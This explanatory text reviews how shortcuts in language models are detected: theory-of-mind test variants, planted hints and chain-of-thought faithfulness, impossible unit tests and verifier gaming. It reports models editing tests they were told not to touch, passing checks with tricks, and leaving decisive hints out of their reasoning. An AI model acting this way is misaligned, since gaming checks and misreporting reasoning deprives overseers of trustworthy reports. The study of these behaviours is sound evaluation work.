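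Ullman's changes make these answers wrong. He asked two questions about each altered story. The first was what the person believes. In stories about the bag, the second was what Sam, who is delighted to have found it, loves eating. In stories about the cat, the second was where the person will look for the cat. The table shows the probability, in percent, that GPT-3.5 gave to the original answer.

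| Change to the story | What the person believes | What Sam loves eating, or where the person will look |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95 | 36 |
| Sam can't read | 98 | 78 |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her what is in the bag | 97 | 81 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87 | 63 |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94 | 90 |
| The cat is on the basket, then on the box | 97 | 74 |
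| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97 | 94 |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99 | 54 |

These are signature errors of a shortcut that predicts people will believe labels and look for things in their original place. Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 correctly but gets 213 × 261 completely wrong, it has probably memorised answers, even though its average is above 99%.

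The argument is strongest when a shortcut predicts the failures, as it does here, but one story in one wording is still fragile evidence. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 favoured "popcorn" when asked what Sam loves eating. An earlier version of the paper had reported the opposite, apparently because of an accidental double space in the prompt. With the extra space, "chocolate" became the more probable answer.

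### Do people pass the altered tests?

Ullman assumed that his changes wouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues checked this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), which compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with 1,907 people. They collected the data in 2023, so the models they tested are now several generations old.

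On ordinary false-belief stories, people and all three models were almost always right. The test included control stories in which the second character moves a different object, so the first object stays where its owner left it. A model that always names the last place mentioned would fail both kinds of story. But one that always names the place where the owner left the object would pass both, so these near-perfect scores can't rule out that shortcut. The story in which Mark phones John can rule it out, because John then knows about the move and the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

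Strachan and colleagues tested the models and 757 people on the cat story with Ullman's four changes, and on two similar stories changed in the same ways. The supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) reports that people also failed when the containers were transparent or the object was on them instead of in them. They tended to answer that the character would look where he or she had left the object. Failure on these two changes is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a theory of mind. People did better when the character had heard about the move in advance, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still failed, so that result is better evidence of a difference between the models and people.

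Newer models show a similar pattern. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning models got the answers completely wrong only on alterations 2A and 2B. These are Ullman's labels for the transparent containers and the change from "in" to "on", the two alterations that people also failed. In one of these problems, Claude's reasoning summary called the story "a classic false belief task", which suggests that it was following the familiar script. The paper argues instead that the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene. People's errors are compatible with either explanation.

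### Recognising a faux pas

A faux pas is a remark that offends someone because the speaker doesn't know or has forgotten something. In one of the stories that Strachan and colleagues used, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round and says, "Oh, those curtains are horrible, I hope you're going to get some new ones." After each story, the models and people answered four questions. The last and most important was whether the speaker knew the relevant fact, here that the curtains were new, and the expected answer was always "no".

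Each model was run on the stories 15 times. GPT-4 did clearly worse than people, and GPT-3.5 got nearly every story wrong. LLaMA2-70B, which had the worst results on the other tests, did better than people and scored perfectly in all but one run.

The GPT models hardly ever answered that the speaker knew, which happened in only two of 349 responses. They usually replied that the story didn't give enough information, although they recognised that Jill would feel hurt. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations:

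- Failure of inference: the model doesn't infer that the speaker was unaware.
- Buridan's ass: the model can produce several explanations but can't choose between them, like the donkey in the fable that starves between two equally good bales of hay.
- Hyperconservatism: the model can identify the likeliest explanation but is too cautious to commit to it.

To separate these possibilities, the researchers asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know. A model that fails to make the inference shouldn't give "didn't know" as a plausible explanation. A model that can't choose should present several explanations as equally likely, and one that is merely too cautious should now answer "didn't know".

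GPT-4 gave that answer every time. GPT-3.5 also improved, though it needed a follow-up question for about 3% of the items and didn't recognise the faux pas in about 9%. Strachan and colleagues concluded that the GPT models' original answers came from excessive caution, possibly because their developers had trained them not to state things without evidence.

The new results fit this explanation best, but they don't show that GPT-4 made the inference when it answered the original question. When the researchers re-marked the original answers, giving credit for any mention that the speaker might not have known, the scores hardly rose. GPT-4 may have considered the possibility only when the new question raised it. Its explanations were also often circular. In an example from the supplement, GPT-4's reason for thinking that Lisa didn't know was that she made the comment "without realizing that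 Jill had just purchased them".

One referee thought a non-committal answer was reasonable for the story that the researchers first used as their example, about an uncle who dislikes apple pie (*Peer Review Information*, Nature Human Behaviour, 2024). Only 78% of people gave the expected answer to that story, compared with 92% for the one about the curtains, which replaced it as the example. So for some stories, it is questionable to count a cautious answer as an error.

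Another referee pointed out that an over-cautious model should also do badly at interpreting hints, which requires going beyond what the speaker says, yet GPT-4 did slightly better than people on that test. Strachan and colleagues reply that a model can answer a question about a hint by speculating freely, while the faux pas question requires it to commit to one conclusion. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

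### A habit of answering "didn't know"

The same referee objected that the correct answer never varied, so a model could pass by giving the same answer every time. To demonstrate this, the referee asked GPT-4 whether someone "in the story" had said something they shouldn't have, without giving it a story. In 15 trials, it nearly always answered "yes". The researchers replied that a tendency to answer "yes" would lower the score on the main question, where the correct answer is "no". But a tendency to answer "no" would raise that score, and a tendency to choose "didn't know" would raise the score on the reworded version.

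A model that always answers "didn't know" gets 100% if every story contains a faux pas, but 50% if the speaker knew in half of the stories.

LLaMA2-70B's surprisingly good results led the researchers to write new stories with three possible endings. In one, Michael was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school. At a reunion, his former classmate Amanda says one of three things to him:

- Faux pas: she describes an awkward boy who wrote poetry and hopes he isn't there.
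- Neutral: she asks for directions to the bar.
- Knowledge implied: she asks whether he still writes poems.

The question is whether Amanda more likely knew or didn't know that Michael was the boy from her class. Each model answered six such stories 15 times with each ending, always in a new chat. Nine hundred people answered one item each.

People and both GPT models answered "didn't know" more often after the faux pas than after the neutral remark, and "knew" more often when the remark implied that the speaker knew. GPT-4 still gave unsure answers unusually often, in 42 of 90 cases after the neutral remark, compared with 28 of 303 for people.

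LLaMA2-70B's answers didn't differ significantly between the neutral and knowledge-implied endings. This is only weak evidence that they were the same, because the results were less than twice as probable if there was no difference as if there was one. LLaMA2-70B chose "didn't know" more often after the faux pas than after the neutral ending, so its answers depended at least partly on the story.

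The clearest sign of a habit is in the model's answers to the first question, whether someone had said something they shouldn't have. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers.

| | Faux pas | Neutral | Knowledge implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84 | 19 | 30 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 15 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 71 | 88 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

LLaMA2-70B found something offensive even in a question about where the bar was. It is therefore likely that a response bias, a tendency to give a certain answer whatever the question, accounts for much of its success on the original test. (Over-activation in the car wash experiments, where models took the car without needing it, is another such habit.)

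### Repeating the last value or copying the only one

Short, artificial stories make it easier to exclude response habits in advance. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested beliefs about beliefs with very short items. In one, Ben believes a cup is blue, but Anna knows it is red. The model has to complete the sentence "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is", and the correct answer is "blue".

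The researchers randomised the order of the clauses, so a model that repeats the last colour mentioned is right only when that is Ben's colour. They also included two colours, so copying a colour from the text isn't enough. In a comparison version with only one colour, copying works. The table shows the expected percentage of correct answers for four strategies.

| Strategy | Two colours, Ben's last | Two colours, Ben's first | One colour |
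|---|---|---|---|
| Track Ben's belief | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Repeat the last colour | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Pick one of the colours mentioned at random | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Give the cup's real colour if the text states it, otherwise copy | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A model with 3 billion parameters scored 94% with one colour and 28% with two. The first score alone would suggest that it could track beliefs. The second is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model must have been systematically choosing the wrong colour. Steele and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards the real colour.

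A test therefore needs some items that a model can't get right without the ability in question, and others on which a fixed response habit gives the wrong answer. A model can pass one-colour items just by copying, so they can't show that it lacks the ability. If every story contains a faux pas, the test can't detect a habit of answering "didn't know", because that answer is always right.

Steele and colleagues call the difference in accuracy between the two orders the order gap. It can also reveal a habit that a fairly high average accuracy would hide. In a simpler task, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. Qwen2.5-3B completed "Carol thinks the cup is" correctly 87% of the time, but its order gap was 28 percentage points. If both orders were equally common, it was right almost every time in one and about 73% of the time in the other.

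A habit may also appear in only one kind of story. Llama-3.1-8B scored 88% on the items about Anna and Ben's beliefs. On stories about an object that someone had moved, as in the Sally and Anne test, it scored between 57% and 65%, with an order gap of 60 to 70 points. On those stories, it mostly chose a location by its position in the text.

### When a new wording supplies the answer

An experimenter who keeps rewording a question until the model succeeds may have told it the answer. This is a weak objection to the reworded faux pas question, which names both options and favours neither, but a stronger one to wordings that add information.

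In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) reworded the transparent-container story one step at a time to find out where GPT-4 went wrong. In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. Across 14 stories asked 20 times each, GPT-4 correctly chose the actual contents in only 20% of its answers.

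Replacing "transparent" with "see-through", or adding that anyone can see inside, made no difference. Adding that Anna then looks at the container raised accuracy to 40%, and adding that she "recognizes what is inside" raised it to 90%. Two controls helped less, with accuracy at 27% when she recognised what the label said and 56% when she visualised what was inside. So the extra length and the mention of a mental state explain only part of the improvement.

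Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 wasn't relying only on resemblance to familiar problems, because the successful wording was no closer to the original false-belief stories than the unsuccessful ones were. This seems right, but the sentence about recognising the contents also tells the model what Anna knows, which it was supposed to infer. Pi and colleagues accept that this inference is arguably a crucial part of a theory of mind. GPT-4's success shows that it could use the fact once it was stated, as could the models that improved on the Explicit questions in CORE-100.

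The correct answer was also always what the container held, so the added phrase may have helped partly by drawing attention to the contents. One could check this by using an opaque container and adding a sentence saying that Anna's brother has looked inside and recognised the contents. Anna has seen only the label, so she should still expect jam. A model that answers "ice cream" because the text mentions recognising the contents would be wrong.

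Steele and colleagues' work raises the same problem. A 7-billion-parameter base model (one not further trained to follow instructions) scored 9% on the items about Anna and Ben, while the instruction-trained version scored 94%. The base model's score rose to 99% when the prompt split the task into two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of that belief. They infer that the base model had the ability but needed a cue.

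In these stories, however, Anna is right about what Ben believes, so the first step already produces the final answer. A better test would be a story in which Anna is mistaken about Ben's belief and the correct answer is a third colour. In another experiment, Steele and colleagues used stories in which the two beliefs differ, but only one model, a base model with 14 billion parameters, answered them well enough to study.

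Worked examples in the prompt can likewise bring out an ability or teach a new strategy. With four examples, the 3B model again scored 87% on the task about what Carol saw, but its score no longer depended on the order of events. On items that state both what someone believes and what is true, four examples raised the 7B base model's score to 95%, but they taught the 3B model a strategy that depended on the order of the clauses.

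## Planting a hint or an impossible requirement to see whether the model takes the shortcut

In the designs described so far, experimenters have to guess which shortcuts a model might use and find questions where those shortcuts fail. They can also put a shortcut into the prompt and measure how often the model takes it. The shortcut may be a hint that suggests an answer, or a faulty check that the model can pass without doing the task.

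### Measuring the effect of a hint

Suppose a prompt contains a multiple-choice question and the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If h is the suggested answer, the effect of the hint is

P(answer h | hint) − P(answer h | no hint).

When the model changes its answer to the hinted answer h, experimenters then check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. They call it faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its answer, so a chain of thought that leaves out a decisive hint is at least suspect.

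In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. For each question, the experimenter picks one of the three options the model didn't choose as h, adds the hint and asks again. This time 300 answers change to h, 100 change to one of the two remaining options, and 600 stay the same.

The hint can't take credit for all 300 changes, because some would have happened by chance. The 100 changes to options that nobody suggested, about 50 for each option, show how often this happens. If chance changes are equally likely to land on any option, about 50 of the 300 answers would have changed to h anyway. The effect of the hint is then

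300/1,000 − 50/1,000 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points.

The share of chains that mention the hint needs the same correction. If 75 of the 300 chains mention it, the raw rate is 25%. But 50 of the 300 answers changed by chance, so we wouldn't expect their chains to mention the hint. Leaving those 50 out gives a better estimate of 75/250, or 30%.

The assumption about chance changes fails when h is the correct answer. A model that got a question wrong is more likely to switch to the right option than to another wrong one, so the correction will be too small. It is safer to ask the question several times without the hint and count how often h comes up. (Any added sentence may change some answers, so a reworded question would be a stricter baseline still.)

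### Hints that the chain of thought leaves out

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) rearranged the options in prompts to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 so that the correct one was always in the same position, for example B. The models then often chose B when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their chains of thought gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

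In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested whether reasoning models are more forthcoming. They added six kinds of hint to questions from two collections, MMLU (school and university subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science):

- Sycophancy: the user mentions which answer he or she favours.
- Consistency: an earlier turn of the conversation shows the model already giving answer h.
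- Visual pattern: a black square marks the correct option in the solved examples, and option h in the question.
- Metadata: a block of technical information about the question includes an answer.
- Grader hacking: the prompt contains the code of a marking program that accepts only h.
- Unethical information: the prompt says that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer.

Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of cases where the hint had influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space is an unlikely reason. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) puts the result well below 20%, which can't be an average if the 25% and 39% figures are right, though it may hold for some kinds of hint.

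Chen and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Rewarding correct answers made the models' chains of thought more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Young reports that models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a similar result for arithmetic problems with hints. In training, 75% of the hints were correct, so a model could score about 75% without doing any arithmetic. As training went on, the model followed wrong hints more often but rarely mentioned them.

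### Deciding what counts as a mention

Young tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 runs, or 29%. In those runs, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Overall, the models acknowledged consistency hints (35.5%) and sycophancy hints (53.9%) least often. So the low figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 don't hold for reasoning models in general.

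A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in what they tell the user. That seems too strong, because a final answer is usually much shorter than the chain before it, and a keyword search also counts chains that mention the hint only to reject it.

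The results also depend on the judge. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For sycophancy hints, agreement between two of the methods was as low as κ = 0.06, barely better than chance.

An independent replication in 2026, carried out largely by an automated research system, ran into the same problem. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 read a question about a patient who refuses insulin and argued at length for option C. It noticed marking code that accepted only B, wrote that it shouldn't rely on this, and finally answered B. One language model judged the chain of thought faithful because it discussed the code and the answer depended on it. Another judged it unfaithful because it argued against using the code. Both readings are defensible. The older judge gave much lower rates overall.

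The replication covered 30 models, including several released in 2026. All of them followed some incorrect hints, although Anthropic had reported that its recent models hardly used such hints any more. All 30 acknowledged a hint more often when it was wrong than when it was right, by 34 percentage points for the typical model. This gap fell to 19 points after the experimenters dropped questions that the model sometimes answered correctly without a hint, so part of the apparent dishonesty about correct hints came from models solving the question themselves on the second attempt.

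### Leaving something out and getting something wrong

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that a chain of thought can omit a hint and still be faithful. A model carries out many computations in parallel, and any account in words must leave most of them out. On this view, a chain that doesn't mention the hint is incomplete, but what it includes may still be true.

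Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models from the Llama and Gemma families. When a hint changed a model's answer, the chain of thought left out the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then replaced the chains that left it out with three dots and asked for the answer again. If the answer changed, the model must have been using what it had written. This happened in roughly 20% to 40% of cases for Llama-3.2-3B with the hint about the professor. In a later version of the paper, they report that many such chains from reasoning models are also faithful according to other tests.

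They also sampled 128 chains for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. If n of the chains lead to the suggested answer and c of those mention the hint, this probability is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. For Gemma-3-4b and the hint about the professor, it came close to 0.9 at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava infer that much of the silence was incompleteness, because genuine unfaithfulness should give a flat curve.

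This inference is weak. If every chain has the same 13.4% chance of mentioning the hint, the probability that at least one of 16 does so is

1 − 0.866¹⁶ ≈ 0.90.

The curve would rise like this even if the other 86.6% of the chains were thoroughly misleading. A user also normally sees one chain, not 16. The more useful finding is that extra attempts hardly raised the curve for hints given as metadata or black squares, so the models almost never mentioned those hints.

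It is fair to distinguish incomplete explanations from false ones, but the distinction helps little when someone reads the chain of thought to find out which strategy the model used, because the missing detail is the one that would identify the strategy.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) offers a different reply. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models questions that they couldn't feasibly answer without a clue. Some clues were complicated enough that the models needed a chain of thought to use them. When a model used one of these clues, its chain of thought almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that it had.

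METR's result is compatible with Anthropic's. A model can copy "the answer is B" without writing anything about it, but if the clue gives the answer as the result of a long calculation, the model has to do that calculation somewhere. METR's result therefore gives some reason to trust chains of thought when using the shortcut takes work, but none when the model only has to copy a letter.

### Tests that contradict the task

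Programming tasks often come with unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether a program gives the expected output. A model can pass them by writing the program the task describes or one that merely satisfies the tests.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) distinguishes these two strategies by changing a task's tests so that they contradict its description. For example, the task may be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires it to reject 7. A correct function fails this test, but a function with an extra line that returns "false" for 7 passes. Any pass therefore shows that the model satisfied the tests rather than the description.

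Each task had two versions. In the one-off version, a single test expects the wrong output. In the conflicting version, the original test remains and a second test demands a different output for the same input, so no consistent program can pass both. Zhong and colleagues made 349 tasks of each version from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in large software projects, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems. They instructed models to stop and report any flawed test, and not to modify the tests.

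GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks, and o3 passed 49%. The rates were much lower on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed three of the 103 one-off tasks (2.9%).

The Claude models mostly edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks. For example, when a test required an error code to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 created an object that counts as equal to any text.

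The wording of the instructions made a large difference. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 92% with a loose prompt and 1% with the strictest one, while o3 went from over 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt included instructions to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which is impossible on these tasks, so a model that chose the tests wasn't clearly ignoring the user's wishes. The rates stayed above 85% with a second prompt that left out the request to pass the tests, but that prompt also had no instructions for handling a contradiction. GPT-5's 54% on SWE-bench is better evidence of a shortcut, because the prompt there did include such instructions.

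Letting models end the task by requesting human intervention also helped. With this option, GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Most of the two OpenAI models' passes therefore depended on a set-up that kept reporting failed tests and offered no simple way to stop.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the contradictory tests, but some of its changes didn't create a real contradiction. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues discarded the changed tests that a known solution or an empty one could pass. They couldn't do this for LiveCodeBench because they had no standard solutions. But honest code would pass a faulty item under any prompt, so GPT-5's 1% pass rate with the strictest prompt suggests that very few items were faulty.

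### Renaming the objects

A model can also satisfy a check without breaking any explicit instruction about tests. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule that explains which go east. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a suitable rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

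A problem can have many correct rules, so a program usually checks a rule by applying it to the trains in the problem. But the answer "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound" also passes this check, although it isn't a rule and implies nothing about any other train.

Helff and colleagues developed Isomorphic Perturbation Testing to detect such answers. A program renames the trains and cars, for example turning train0 into t1, without changing their properties. It then applies the model's original answer to the renamed problem. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because train0 no longer exists. The model doesn't answer again, so chance variation between two attempts can't affect the result.

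In symbols, let T be the original problem, T′ the renamed one and H the model's answer. H is a shortcut if it passes on T but fails on T′. The shortcut rate is

N_S / N,

where N_S is the number of shortcuts and N the number of problems.

Each model answered 1,000 problems, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The table shows the results for six models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. The second and third columns are for the 250 hardest problems.

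| Model | Solved with a real rule (%) | Passed with a shortcut (%) | Shortcuts in all 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 0.4 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44 | 23.6 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23 | 7.2 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3 | 73.6 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 2.8 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the hardest problems, GPT-5 nano would have scored about 77% and GPT-5 about 50% under the ordinary check. With renaming, GPT-5 nano's score drops to 3%.

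Some of the shortcuts looked like rules. In one, GPT-5 listed cars by name, such as the first car of train 0, and wrote that a train goes east if it has any of them. Renaming exposes these too, because the cars also get new names. It would not expose a list that identifies each train by its properties, such as "a train with a short red car and a long blue one, or a train with three green cars". To catch that, a tester would have to apply the rule to trains that weren't in the problem.

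Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check decides whether an answer earns a reward. None of the models they classify as trained without this method took the shortcut. The evidence is good for GPT-4o and the other older GPT models, although Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. It is weaker for the Ministral models, because only about half of their answers had valid syntax.

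Several models trained with the method also took no shortcuts, including two OLMo-3 models and GPT-5 mini at low effort. GPT-5 nano accounts for nearly three quarters of the shortcuts. OLMo-3.1 had more of the same kind of training as OLMo-3 32B and took 13 shortcuts.

A training experiment supports the causal claim more directly. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train problems for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy using the ordinary check and the other using the check with renaming. The first copy scored about the same on both checks until about step 250. After that, its reward from the ordinary check kept rising while its score with renaming levelled off, and the gap grew to about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy showed almost no gap. So a faulty check can teach a model this shortcut, at least at this size, but the experiment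 doesn't show that GPT-5 nano learned it the same way.

### Answers that the model settles on too early

A model that copies an answer doesn't need to reason before choosing it, so in principle one can detect copying by interrupting the chain of thought and making the model answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) credits the idea to Lanham and colleagues (2023), who used early answering to test whether a model needs its chain of thought at all.

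Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, turned it into a test for shortcuts. After each step in the chain, they added a marker that makes the model begin its final answer and recorded the probability pᵢ of each possible next token. They measured the model's commitment by

C = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is zero when one token has all the probability and becomes more negative as the probability spreads out. With natural logarithms, four equally likely tokens give C = −1.39, while probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give C = −0.17. Plotting C over the course of the chain gives a curve, and the area under it is large if the model commits early.

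One study planted three kinds of shortcut in mathematics problems. In the first, a professor suggests the correct answer. In the second, the problem's number is always the answer, and the model can learn this pattern in training. In the third, the program that gives rewards accepts any answer divisible by 5. For the first two, a response counted as a shortcut if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. For the third, a response counted as a shortcut if its answer passed the faulty program and failed a correct one.

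Commitment was typically high near the start of shortcut responses, while it grew gradually in other responses. Zhang and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well the area under the curve separates the two groups. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut response scores higher than a randomly chosen other response, so guessing gives 0.5. Across three models, the values were 0.78 to 0.83 for the professor's hint, 0.86 to 0.94 for the problem number and 0.90 to 0.95 for the faulty program. Detection was harder for questions about computer code, where the values for Qwen2.5-3B were between 0.64 and 0.77.

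On the mathematics problems, the method also identified shortcuts from the commitment curve better than GPT-4o did by reading the chains of thought. When the hint was the problem number, the method detected Qwen2.5-3B's shortcuts with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.90, compared with 0.62 for GPT-4o.

In the first two settings, the definition of a shortcut can count chance differences between attempts as shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult problems, which a model may solve on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time and ignores the hint. When it answers correctly with the hint, it would answer incorrectly without the hint 70% of the time, and the definition would count all of these cases as shortcuts. Asking each question several times would reduce this error.

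The third setting avoids this because both programs mark the same answer. But the shortcut there can be as simple as answering "10" to every question. The model's answer is then certain before it writes a word, so high detection rates are less surprising.

A model may also commit early because the question is easy for it. The curve would then look like that of a shortcut, even if the model would give the same answer without any hint. The experiment used hard problems, which made such cases less common, but they would be frequent in ordinary use. All three models were also small, with 3 or 4 billion parameters.

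### From planted cues to ordinary tasks

A planted cue can show that a model would use this cue if someone offered it. It can't show how often the model uses such cues on ordinary tasks, because that also depends on how often they occur there:

P(cue present and used) = P(cue present) × P(used | cue present).

The experiments estimate how often a model follows a hint when there is one, but not how often the questions people ask it contain hints. Hints' overall effect on its answers depends on both rates. For example, using invented numbers, if a model follows 30% of hints and 2% of questions contain one, hints determine about 0.6% of its answers.

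The second factor may also differ outside the experiment. A model may cheat on the tests only when honest code fails, and on an impossible task honest code always fails. GPT-5's 54% cheating rate on the conflicting tasks therefore doesn't mean that 54% of its ordinary solutions are fake. Some ordinary solutions are fake, though. Zhong and colleagues read some of the solutions that an automated monitor had flagged on unaltered tasks, and most of them were cheating.

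Following a hint isn't always a mistake. If a professor who is usually right suggests an answer, it is reasonable for someone who is unsure to take it. The hint is still a shortcut, but a model that uses it may be weighing evidence sensibly. This defence doesn't apply to leaked marking code, which has nothing to do with the subject of the question. Nor does it excuse a model for presenting the professor's answer in its chain of thought as the result of independent reasoning.

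*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for misleading chains of thought without planting anything. The paper asks a model pairs of questions that cannot both be answered "yes", such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. If the model answers "yes" to both and gives a plausible argument each time, something other than the arguments must have influenced at least one answer. The paper found such cases, but they were rare. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, though not entirely faithful. The method shows that something unstated influences answers to ordinary questions, but the experimenter still has to find out what it is, for instance by guessing a cue and planting it.

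## Comparing a targeted edit with an ordinary rewording

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. They had removed the questions in which gender matters, so the swap should not have changed any answers. But the model they tested, a small reasoning model with 8 billion parameters trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, changed 14.9% of its answers. This looks like evidence that it diagnoses men and women differently.

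They then kept the gender the same and had another model paraphrase one sentence in each question, and the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The two rates differ by about seven questions out of 919, which could easily be chance (p = 0.27). As with planted hints, some answers would have changed anyway, so the rate after changing the gender shows that the model is unstable but not that it is sensitive to gender.

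A model of the same kind with 70 billion parameters changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.038), so gender may have had an effect of its own, though one closer to 1.4 percentage points than to 7.4.

### What else an edit changes

An experimenter who changes a patient's gender in a text by replacing "he" with "she" also changes how common the resulting phrases are. Other edits affect the grammar or the length. An intervention that makes several changes at once is a compound treatment.

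The same problem arises in medicine. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, give the example of an operation that several surgeons perform with different results. "The effect of surgery" then has no single value, because it depends on who operates. Let Y(a, k) be a patient's outcome when treatment a comes in version k. Treatment variation irrelevance is the assumption that

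Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′)

for all versions k and k′ of the same treatment.

For a language model, a could be the patient's gender and k the wording that conveys it, such as "28F" or "a woman of 28". If the model recommends a clinic visit with one wording but not the other, the assumption fails, and the effect of gender isn't uniquely defined.

Some wordings are also more natural than others. People often write "president" without mentioning race, so "Black president" is more common than "White president". Kohankhaki et al. (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, suggest that such asymmetries in training text can make a model appear biased when experimenters compare the two phrases.

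Yang and colleagues take three possible remedies from the literature on causal inference:

- Specify the intervention more narrowly, until the remaining differences between versions don't matter. For example, one could study the effect of replacing "28M" with "28F" instead of the effect of gender in general.
- Vary the wording systematically and show that the effect is stable.
- Establish conditions under which an average effect across versions is meaningful and can be estimated.

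An average can be the most useful quantity. A patient who can't choose the surgeon needs to know how the operation turns out on average. Similarly, a hospital that can't control how patients describe themselves needs to know how a language model performs on average across their descriptions.

Yang and colleagues use a version of the third remedy. They estimate the effect of rewording alone and test whether the targeted edit has a larger one. The result is an average over the particular edits they made, so it still isn't the effect of gender in general.

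### Matching the paraphrase to the edit

The procedure has five steps:

1. Make the targeted edit, turning each prompt p into p′, and calculate the share of tokens it changes.
2. Have a language model paraphrase the original prompt, changing about the same share of tokens. Call the result p″.
3. Give all three prompts to the model under test, and measure how far its output for p′ and its output for p″ diverge from its output for p.
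4. Subtract the second divergence from the first: Δ = d(p, p′) − d(p, p″).
5. Test whether the average of Δ over all prompts is greater than zero.

In one prompt, a 28-year-old woman asks about an ache in her arms when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one of the 58 tokens, so the paraphrase also changes one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

Matching the size of the two edits matters because larger rewordings change more answers. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about whether patients could look after themselves at home in 6% of cases when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when they changed 60%. Compared with a paraphrase that changed 40% of the tokens, a gender swap that changed 2% would seem to have no effect even if gender did affect the answers.

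The test in the last step is a paired t-test. With N prompts, it uses

t = mean(Δ) / (s / √N),

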